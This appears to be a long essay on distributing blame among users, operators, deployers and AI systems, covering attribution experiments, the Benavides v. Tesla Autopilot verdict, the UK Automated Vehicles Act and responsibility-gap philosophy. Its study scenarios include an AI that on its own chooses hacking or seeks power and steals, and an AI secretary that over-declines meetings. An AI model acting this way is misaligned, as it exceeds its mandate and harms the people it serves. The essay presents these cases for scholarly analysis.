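In other experiments, people judge the machine more harshly. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told people about a user and an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user orders the hacking. In another, the user only asks the AI to make money, and the AI picks hacking as the method. In a third, the AI decides on its own to seek power and steals to get it. About 160 people each read one version.

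When the user ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the AI chose the method, they gave the AI 74 and the user 50. The scores barely changed when the AI also chose the goal, with 73 for the AI and 49 for the user. In the last two cases, the user had asked for nothing illegal but still received about half of the maximum blame.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants then judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even where both had done the same thing in their roles. When the researchers added the developer to the story, participants considered it a major cause and reduced the user's share, but not the AI's. In the hospital experiments, by contrast, bad design did not reduce the nurse's blame. The nurse had a duty to check the system, whereas the user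 of the money-making AI did not. The result also suggests that users look worse in stories that leave out the developer, like the one heard by the grand jury that indicted Vasquez.

People tend to blame a person less when that person had no means of intervening. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which people moved responsibility to the car or its maker when the driver had no steering wheel, pedals or switch to override it. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024), participants blamed ordinary drivers more than people using an autonomous car, and soldiers more than those who had handed their duties to a robot. They shifted blame to other parties when the human was less involved or did not know about the programming that led to the harm. These results support Elish and Hwang's worry about giving a driver just enough control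 to be at fault. People may still blame a driver more than a passenger because the driver had a steering wheel, even if nobody could have used it in time.

Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* reports that Minjoo Joo of Sookmyung Women's University in Seoul ran experiments based on real incidents. Participants blamed an AI more when they saw its mind as more human-like, and when they had to divide the blame, they tended to give the company less. Blaming the AI here benefits the deployer or developer, whereas in the bank experiments the employee took more of the blame because the AI seemed to lack freedom.

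People sometimes act as if an AI could shield them from blame. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI Delegation Increases Dishonest Behavior in People* (2025) describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, who were more likely to cheat when they could hand the task to an AI. NYU Engelberg Center's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes a smaller experiment in which participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. About 35 percent chose to involve ChatGPT, although it made the process much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less. The AI may have eased their conscience, or selfish people may have been more inclined to use it. Neither result shows that observers would blame them less. Awad and Levine support that idea with an anecdote about American judges who consult risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant.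 After one released person was linked to a killing, public attention focused on the algorithm instead of the judge.

Companies have tried the same defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's advice, which the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. No employee had relayed the advice to the customer, so the company was the only party that could be held responsible once the tribunal had ruled out the chatbot.

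UnitedHealth, an American insurer, has made the opposite argument to Air Canada, which blamed the machine. Families of deceased patients allege in a lawsuit that UnitedHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, systematically denied necessary care. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, report the company's response that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Having a human in the loop lets a company attribute decisions to people, an option Air Canada did not have.

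In an opinion piece in PNAS, Killoran and Park respond to a long tradition, including Nissenbaum's work, that treats blaming the computer as scapegoating. They agree that software cannot be morally responsible, but argue that investigators should use the public's anger as a clue. They sort complaints into three kinds, drawing partly on the 2024 study of autonomous cars and soldiers. Complaints that nobody understands the system suggest poor transparency, complaints that it overruled people suggest that the deployer gave it too much authority, and moral condemnation suggests that the design or deployment broke a moral rule most people share.

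This seems useful for what people write in their complaints, but less useful for how much they blame the AI. In the first hospital experiment, people blamed the AI practically the same amount whether or not a nurse was overseeing it, and in the second, their blame did not vary with the quality of the design. These blame ratings therefore cannot help anyone find the fault.

Most of the conflicting results make sense if observers judge people by whether they had a job to do and failed to do it. A standby driver, a nurse with a veto and a member of a loan team all had a job to do, while a passenger did not, nor did someone who asked an AI to make money and could not have expected a crime. Observers rarely seem to consider whether anyone could have done the job.

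### From vignettes to juries and employers

Awad and Levine expect juries to go too easy on carmakers when driver and car both fail. They see support for this in the reaction to two real crashes. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. That crash had helped to prompt the research, so the reaction to it is weak confirmation. The other crash, Uber's in Tempe, came after the first two studies, but its operator really had been looking away.

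Ratings of invented stories may still be a reasonable guide to first reactions. Awad and Levine note that when people respond differently to real and hypothetical cases, they differ mostly in what they would do themselves, and less in how they judge others. First reactions affect press coverage, and perhaps how prosecutors and companies expect the public to respond.

Trials differ from these experiments in many more ways. Jurors hear experts, receive instructions on the law and have to agree with one another. They may also have to divide fault into shares that add up to 100 percent, whereas participants in most of these experiments could blame everyone heavily at once. Blame ratings of 73 for the driver and 57 for the car could therefore correspond to many different verdicts. The Florida jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put most of the fault on the driver but a third on the carmaker, which is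 consistent with the experiments but could not have been predicted from them. The evidence that jurors hear probably matters most. An expert on automation complacency would tell them what Beckers and colleagues' participants did not know, and the defence in a criminal case has a strong reason to call one.

Employers' decisions are even harder to predict, because none of these studies observed employers. Nyilasy and colleagues asked ordinary people to imagine a bank's internal investigation and measured their opinions instead of dismissals or warnings. A real employer knows more than a survey participant about who had the time and authority to act. It also has an interest in who is blamed, since blaming the reviewer may spare the managers who set the quota.

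## How courts and statutes divide fault between driver and carmaker

Civil courts in most American states can divide fault for an accident by percentage, a rule known as comparative fault, whereas an employer investigating an accident can blame just one person. Suppose a jury values an injury at $1 million and finds the driver 70 percent at fault and the carmaker 30 percent. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so the carmaker would owe $300,000. Some other states let the injured person collect the full $1 million from either party.

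Elish and Hwang worried about drivers having just enough control to be at fault, but they assumed that responsibility must fall entirely on one side. Under comparative fault, courts can divide responsibility between the driver and the carmaker, though the company can still argue that the driver was the only cause. Tesla argued this in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which produced the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system, Autopilot.

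### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, to Key Largo, a trip of about 100 miles, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class it as a Level 2 system, meaning the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the driving.

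Near the end of the trip, McGee was on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with almost no lighting. Autopilot limited its own speed to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph. He was on the phone with American Airlines, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

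Beth Bloom, the federal judge who heard the case in southern Florida, set out the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. At 62 mph, the car was then about 150 feet away, too close for a driver to react and stop.

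McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about eleven seconds at that speed, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. The dashboard had also displayed a message, 66 seconds before impact, that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. He therefore had effective control and failed to use it, much like the operator in Tempe. He settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant at the trial, but the jury could still assign him a share of the fault.

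### Warnings and the name "Autopilot"

Tesla said it had warned McGee repeatedly. He had to accept Autosteer's limitations on the touchscreen before first using it, and each time he turned it on, a message told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual said Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, and that drivers should never depend on the car to avoid a collision.

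In *Goldsmith*, the airliner case, a printed warning was enough to protect the autopilot's manufacturer, but Bloom did not let Tesla's warnings end the case before trial. Florida law usually bars claims about the wording of a warning the user never read, but makes an exception if the manufacturer made the warning hard to read. Stempel (2025) reports that the claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual displayed on a touchscreen.

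Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn drivers about the danger of not watching the road, because that danger was obvious. Bloom thought the relevant question was whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which a jury had to decide. McGee had testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. These beliefs are compatible, since a captain can be responsible for a flight and still expect the copilot to help.

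The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged this confidence. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, had called the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Tesla had said in a commercial, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". That sentence plainly describes nominal responsibility, although McGee was in fact legally and practically in charge of his car.

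The evidence that the name had misled him was weaker. Nobody showed that he had seen the commercial, and he did not think statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had influenced his purchase. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings, who had written about the Patriot missile operators, conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name confused users.

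### Monitoring the driver

The plaintiffs' best evidence concerned how Tesla dealt with inattentive drivers. Autopilot warned drivers when it did not detect their hands on the wheel, and after repeated warnings it locked them out, a penalty Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. He had one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash and was one warning away from another.

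Tesla had recorded all this but had not given McGee more training or significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. The plaintiffs' other expert, Alan Moore, proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced shutdowns, a limit McGee would have reached many times.

Tesla (2025) said in its post-trial motion that its system had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last twenty seconds. The company took this as proof that he was driving the car himself and that better monitoring would have made no difference. But the system registered nothing wrong while he was looking for a phone on the floor, which shows that hands on the wheel are a weak measure of attention. Cameras that watch the driver's face already existed, though Tesla said only four car models used them at the time.

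A second dispute concerned where Autopilot could be used. Tesla instructed drivers in the manual to use Autosteer only on highways, but the software let them turn it on elsewhere, including on Card Sound Road. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla pointed out that of the more than 70 models offering driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it to mapped roads. Tesla considered the Cadillac system a different kind of product because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

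Following common industry practice is a reasonable defence against hindsight, but a weaker one for a company whose own manual warned against the use its software allowed. Causation was harder for the plaintiffs to prove. People dropped phones and ran stop signs before Autopilot existed, and Cummings admitted that it would be speculative to say what McGee would have done without it. Bloom held that the plaintiffs needed to show that a defect was probably a substantial factor in the crash, and a harm can have several such causes. They did not have to rule out with certainty that McGee would have crashed anyway.

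Tesla had a stronger answer on braking. It said that emergency braking in 2019 was designed to react to the back of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. No car on the market, it said, would have stopped for the side of a parked vehicle while the driver was pressing the accelerator. The car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", which collects data for future features and cannot control the vehicle. Braking for every object outside the lane would also have caused false alarms, the problem that led Uber to build a one-second pause into its software.

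### From 33 percent to $243 million

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent at fault and McGee 67 percent. The jury awarded Benavides Leon's parents $59 million for their pain and suffering, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Angulo's damages were $70 million, according to Tesla's motion. Tesla owed a third of this compensation, plus punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

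| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

McGee's share of the compensation was $86.43 million, and nobody outside the settlement knows how much of it he or his insurer paid. Tesla did not have to pay any of that share, so its liability share, the fraction of the cost of the harm that fell on the company, was 33 percent. But punitive damages, which the jury did not divide by fault, made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed.

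Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla for a crash that was mainly the driver's fault. The objection confuses how much a company contributed to a harm with how badly it behaved. A company could have a one-third share in causing a death and still have shown gross disregard for safety. Whether Tesla did is a separate question, and punitive damages under Florida law require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

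The outcome may also depend on who sues. Marquette University Law School notes that an earlier jury had cleared Tesla in a fatal crash where the driver had been drinking and was among those suing. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing at the roadside and had never agreed to supervise the car. Participants in Beckers and colleagues' experiment often blamed the driver because he had accepted that duty, but his acceptance is no reason to deny compensation to bystanders.

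### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, in case No. 26-10858. Tesla's supporters filed briefs in July, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet.

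*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering a safety feature. The plaintiffs claimed that this car needed face cameras and limits on where driver assistance works because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. In the Chamber's view, Tesla might have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance, and other companies will conclude the same.

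The concern that the verdict would discourage useful technology is serious if such features save lives. But a feature that takes over part of a driver's work also changes how the driver behaves, so it is reasonable to expect its maker to plan for that. The verdict would discourage useful technology only to the extent that juries punish companies for risks they could not sensibly have reduced, and Tesla had McGee's 23 strikeouts in its own records.

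The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of fault. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned drivers against misusing it. Federal courts normally follow state appeal court decisions when they apply state law.

Even if some punitive damages are allowed, the amount may be too high. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation, but the two sides disagree about which figure to use. Bloom used the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million and leaves the award unchanged. The Chamber uses the $42.57 million that Tesla owes, which gives a cap of $127.71 million and would cut Tesla's total bill to $170.28 million. The Chamber cites a Florida Supreme Court decision that compared punitive damages with compensation after the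 reduction for fault. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the compensation it owes, which would cut the total to $85.14 million.

Some politicians want to limit such verdicts by law. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the American site Electrek, describes a Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems. The bill died in committee in March 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have since backed Tesla's appeal.

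### Drivers in criminal court

Criminal courts cannot divide guilt by percentage. A jury that thinks a carmaker contributed to a death must still find the driver guilty or not guilty, and if prosecutors charge only the driver, the jury does not decide the company's guilt. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber.

Kevin Aziz Riad's case followed the same course. On 29 December 2019, eight months after the Key Largo crash, his Model S left a freeway in the Los Angeles suburb of Gardena with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people inside. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. It was probably the first felony case in the United States against a driver using a partly automated system of this kind. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation.

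Like McGee, Riad had a hand on the wheel, according to a Tesla engineer's testimony at an early hearing. In McGee's case, this became part of an argument about whether Tesla monitored its drivers properly. Riad's plea meant that no jury had to consider what the company might have done differently. This difference came as much from the kind of court as from anything the two men did.

Sometimes the evidence points much more strongly to the driver. In 2026, the NTSB examined a crash in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

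Tesla also says that McGee overrode its system, but "overrode" can describe very different situations. McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20 percent of the way, and both sides agreed that Autopilot remained at least partly engaged until shortly before the impact. It kept steering while he controlled the speed. A fully pressed accelerator makes it much harder to argue that the driver was relying on the car, though it does not explain why the driver pressed it.

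### What settlements leave open

Few of these disputes reach a jury. Fortune (2025) reports that crash lawsuits against Tesla are often dismissed or settled. Tesla turned down an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026), and the verdict came to about four times that amount.

Tesla has since settled at least two other cases over deaths. In June 2026, it settled one over a pedestrian's death in a crash involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver-assistance system. In September, it settled another over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire engine on a California highway in 2023 at about 70 mph with Autopilot on. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports both settlements.

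In the Mendoza case, Judge Vince Chhabria had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed. A trial could therefore have tested the naming argument more directly than *Benavides*, where Bloom had dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation. The Chinese report says Chhabria's ruling led Tesla to settle. That is plausible, but the terms are secret, and a company may settle a case it expects to win, to save costs or avoid publicity.

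A settlement pays the family without a finding of fault, and it does not bind any later court. The evidence may stay private, including records of how other drivers used the system. Even the Benavides verdict has little legal effect beyond its own case, because one jury's fault percentages do not bind the next jury. An appeal ruling would offer more guidance, but only on Florida law and the constitutional limits on damages.

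### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

American courts decide who was at fault after each crash, whereas the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 specifies in advance who is legally responsible for how a self-driving car drives. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in order to step in. The government authorises each vehicle and the features that meet this test.

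Some features need a "user-in-charge", a person who is in position to take control but is not driving. While the feature is on, that person is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. For example, a user-in-charge who was reading the news when an authorised car ran a red light would not be guilty of that offence.

Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. The entity must keep the vehicle driving safely and legally, and regulators can fine it or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding or falsifying safety information can be a crime, for which senior managers may also be liable. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer compensates victims first, so they do not have to wait for regulators or prove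 that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act also regulates the handoff. When the car needs its user to drive, it must issue a "transition demand" that the user can perceive and that leaves enough time to take over. The car must keep driving itself during that time, and must deal safely with the situation if nobody responds. The user's immunity ends when they take control or when the time runs out. Under these rules, an authorised car could not hand over as late as Uber's did.

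The length of the transition period matters a great deal, but the Act does not fix it in seconds. Bainbridge's account of sudden takeovers suggests that a short period could meet a technical standard and still leave a person steering before they understand the road. The requirement that the vehicle cope with a user who never responds offers some protection, but it does not help a user who responds promptly but badly.

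Users must remain fit and qualified to drive, so they cannot be drunk, and must remain able to respond to a transition demand, so they cannot sleep. They also remain responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance, the condition of the car and whether children wear seat belts. A person can control most of these things without watching the road.

The Act became law in May 2024, but its main provisions need further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested how the immunity works after a serious crash.

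Driver assistance falls outside the immunity because it relies on a person to watch the road and intervene. McGee's Autopilot would have failed the Act's test for that reason, and a British driver in his position would face prosecution as an ordinary driver. The Act addresses misleading names by creating new offences for marketing that could lead people to believe an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. But it leaves drivers legally responsible for supervising systems like Autopilot, which people find hard to do for long.

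## When the person who approved deserves the blame

Parliament can make a driver legally responsible for supervising a car, but that does not settle whether the driver deserves blame for a lapse. Philosophers have argued about this kind of question for more than twenty years, starting from the worry that there are some harms for which nobody deserves blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with ordinary machines. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it can predict the results, and accepts responsibility for them by switching the machine on. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement:

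1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so its programmers cannot predict everything it will do. If it learns by trial and error, some mistakes are unavoidable.
3. Operators often cannot supervise such a machine, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
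4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems no one can fairly be held responsible. In one of his examples, a lift learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting.

In a footnote, Matthias considered having a human expert verify each diagnosis made by a cancer-detecting machine and take responsibility for it. He rejected this "trivial solution" because the machine was meant for places that had no expert. Many deployers have since adopted this approach, often with a person who cannot verify much.

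Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, and they cannot control what it learns later. A commander who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, and is therefore responsible if it does. But the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

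Sparrow also saw that an army could blame the commander for an autonomous weapon's actions anyway, which would be unfair. He was describing a moral crumple zone twelve years before Elish's article. Matthias and Sparrow argue that sometimes nobody deserves the blame, while Elish examines cases where the wrong person gets it. An institution can turn a responsibility gap into a moral crumple zone by blaming whoever was closest to what happened.

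But a moral crumple zone can exist without a responsibility gap. At Three Mile Island, managers had put off a repair that required a shutdown, and at Cigna, officials chose what to put on the list. Neither case involved a machine that learned. Clearing the operators and reviewers in such cases still leaves someone to blame, because it draws attention to the managers.

### Denying the gap, filling it or welcoming it

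Matthias's second premise proves less than it appears to. The lift's programmers could not predict that this executive would be stranded that day, but they could foresee that the lift would sometimes leave people waiting, and they could have limited the wait.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) bases an objection on this point. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. She cannot predict what it will do, but she is still to blame when it injures someone, because she was careless. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only when everyone involved took reasonable care, and he says believers in gaps have not explained when that happens. He also doubts that such gaps would do much damage, since people would still have to fear blame for carelessness.

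This is convincing about carelessness, but Königs sets aside harms to which many people contributed, and most moral crumple zones arise from those. Even when a careless person deserves blame, people may not find them among the designers, buyers and managers. One reason, Medsker and Virmani (2026) suggest in *The accountability vacuum*, is that when a company explains a failure by saying that its system acted autonomously, people stop asking who set the system's permissions and who approved its use.

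Tigard goes further than Königs. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he denies that technology creates a gap at all, because he thinks our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with the technology. They may well be, but flexible practices can also lead people to blame the wrong person, as Elish's cases show.

Others accept that there is a responsibility gap and want someone to volunteer to fill it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous robots do. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener asks in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* whether people could take on responsibility just by saying so. The volunteer's standing seems to matter a great deal. A general who promises to answer for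 a weapon has some power to prevent the harm by keeping it off the battlefield, while a junior reviewer who signs a form accepting responsibility for every approval does not have that power.

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome when every option is bad. Choosing which of two patients gets the last ventilator, for example, can haunt a doctor for years, and letting a machine choose could spare the doctor that burden. But this works only if no one is then held responsible for the machine's choice. If the hospital has a doctor sign off on it, the doctor bears the burden again without getting to choose.

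### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to prevent gaps comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2018. Baum, Kiener and colleagues explain both in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

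A reviewer has about a minute and a half for each case. The AI has confused two people and recommends stopping a payment, but only the file shows the mistake, and it takes four minutes to read. The office wants to stop fraudulent payments, and this one is not fraudulent, so a system that tracked the office's reasons would let it through. This system stops it because nobody has time to read the file. Together, the AI and the reviewer track the office's wish to clear 300 cases a day very well, but they respond only to those reasons for or against stopping a payment that fit on the screen.

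The tracing condition is met if there is one suitable person anywhere in the chain. The reviewer knows the screen but probably not how often the system is wrong or what it leaves out. A manager who compared suppliers and set the quota is more likely to know. The arrangement could therefore pass because of the manager while the office blames the reviewer. This makes tracing more useful for finding out who should answer for a decision than for certifying that someone can.

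### An approver who did not set the terms

Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, argues that a system can satisfy both conditions and still apply a standard that nobody judged to be right. A firm buys an AI system that ranks job applicants by how likely they are to become a "high performer". A recruiter decides whom to advance and can override any ranking, which the firm encourages. Everyone can identify who made the decision. But the recruiter never considered what "high performer" should mean. The firm took the definition from its old hiring records and the vendor's settings, and nobody decided that it was the right standard for this job.

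Walton says the recruiter has control over the system's operation but not "authorship" of the decision. Authorship requires someone to exercise judgment about the system's purpose, what counts as a good output, how to check it, whether to act on it, and what goes out under a person's name. Different people can do different parts. A physician who uses AI to draft notes relies on standards set by the medical profession, then corrects each draft to match what happened during the visit before signing it.

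As Walton recognises, the recruiter is not in a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because her control is not limited. She also seems less innocent than the benefits clerk. She could have asked what the ranking measured, and someone whose job includes rejecting applicants ought to ask. That makes her partly to blame for using a poor standard without questioning it, but not for the standard itself, which the firm should have examined before it bought the system.

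Walton also argues that blame runs "downhill", towards the junior, replaceable person least able to refuse it. He bases this on reasoning about what is cheapest for institutions and gives no evidence about whom they dismiss. The Flight 447 convictions and the *Benavides* verdict show that blame sometimes reaches companies, though in both cases this took years and a court case.

Baum and colleagues discuss AI agents that take so many small actions that approving each one would defeat the purpose of using them. They suggest that the human's main work should instead be setting the agent's terms, an approach they call anticipatory oversight. The person who deploys an agent first writes down its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh and the situations in which it must ask. Afterwards, that person reads the record of what the agent did and revises the instructions.

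Their example is the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. Over some weeks, it declines so many meetings that a student loses contact with her supervisor. Each refusal looks reasonable on its own, so approving them one at a time might not have revealed the problem. The head must answer for whether her instructions protected students and whether she checked the record often enough. If her instructions were sound and the agent did not follow them, the provider must answer for the failure.

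This account assigns responsibility sensibly when one person writes the instructions, chooses the agent and reads the records. Baum and colleagues limit it to a single person in charge, and acknowledge that an employer's rules may restrict what that person can write. They also concede that neat instructions and inspection records can create an illusion of control. If a company's managers write the instructions and a junior employee inspects thousands of log entries, the employee could end up in the same position as the clerk.

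### The case for blaming the reviewer

A reviewer who approves a harmful recommendation bears some responsibility for the harm. Reviewers accept the role and are paid for it, and they can refuse to approve a recommendation or complain about their working conditions. Some would also stop being careful if they never had to fear blame.

Accepting a role commits a person to its duties and to the risks they knew about. Matthias's operator accepts responsibility because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the deployer or developer conceals that a system confuses people with similar names, the reviewer has not accepted that risk. Disclosure is not always enough either, because a notice that 2 percent of recommendations are wrong does not help a reviewer find the wrong ones. Sparrow is right that programmers who disclose a flaw pass some responsibility to whoever decides to use the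 system anyway, but the reviewer usually did not make that decision.

Pay creates a duty to do the work properly. If Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening the files, they failed in that duty, even when the denial was correct, because their signatures implied a review they had not done. But an employer that pays for 300 decisions a day cannot fairly complain that each one did not get four minutes of care. Pay can also compensate someone for taking on a financial risk, as an insurance premium does, but a salary does not make an employee guilty of the employer's mistakes.

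Whether someone could have refused depends on what they would have lost by refusing. A well-paid doctor with other job offers can refuse much more easily than a clerk whose right to stay in the country depends on the job. Economic pressure usually reduces blame without removing it, and it excuses less as the expected harm grows. A clerk who knows that an approval will make an innocent family homeless should refuse even at some risk to the job, but has less reason to take that risk over a vague doubt about the quota. Complaining also requires knowing that something is wrong, and the benefits clerk had seen months of recommendations that looked sound. Once a reviewer has reported a flaw and a manager has ordered the work to continue, the manager deserves most of the blame for what that flaw causes.

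Fear of blame makes people more careful only if they have some way to be careful. Under a fixed quota, a reviewer who takes longer over one case has less time for the others. Fear can also push reviewers towards approval. The recruiting director interviewed by Lee and colleagues, for example, felt that only disagreement with the AI needed defending. Deployers respond to blame as well. An office that can dismiss a clerk after each failure has less reason to spend money on giving clerks access to the files. Königs argues that blame discourages carelessness, which is a reason to blame the office when the office was careless.

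### A lawyer and a reviewer

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for court decisions that support a client's case, then files a brief citing three that the chatbot invented. The lawyer deserves the blame because he or she had effective control over the brief. Each citation shows where the decision should be, so the lawyer could have looked up all three in a legal database within minutes. The lawyer had the skill to do this and the authority to leave out any decision that was missing. The chatbot's confident tone is no excuse, because checking sources is part of a lawyer's job.

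A reviewer in a benefits office sees only a case number and a fraud score of 87 out of 100. The score is wrong because the system has merged two people's records, but the reviewer can't tell that from what is on the screen. The reviewer could reject the recommendation, but has no more reason to reject this one than any other with the same score, so blaming the reviewer for the error would be unfair.

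The reviewer deserves less blame than the lawyer because the reviewer lacked the file or the time to read it, not because of lower status. A reviewer who had both but ignored the file would be as careless as the lawyer. And if a law firm gave a junior lawyer one hour to check 200 citations, or 18 seconds each, the firm would deserve much of the blame for any errors the lawyer missed.

Many real cases fall between the two. The chatbot might cite a real decision but misstate a subtle part of the court's reasoning. A quick search would confirm that the decision exists, but only a careful reading would expose the error. The lawyer should still read what they cite, but missing a subtle error after an honest attempt to check is a much smaller fault than never checking.

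### Moral luck

Among equally careless reviewers, who gets blamed depends on chance. Suppose that 100 reviewers each approve 300 proposals a day without reading them, and that one proposal in 10,000 would cause serious harm. After 20 working days, each reviewer will have approved 6,000 proposals, and on average about 45 of the reviewers will have approved at least one that caused serious harm.

This is what philosophers call moral luck, where our judgment of people depends partly on things they did not control. If blame is for carelessness, all 100 reviewers deserve the same amount, and a deployer that checks their work only after a harm will punish fewer than half of them. Some philosophers think that causing harm in itself makes a person more blameworthy, but even if they are right, the other 55 still deserve some blame.

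Luck matters little for the deployer. The 100 reviewers approve 600,000 proposals in those 20 days, so the deployer should expect about 60 serious harms. It may not know which reviewers will approve them, but it can be practically certain that some will, much as Uber could with its 254 operators.

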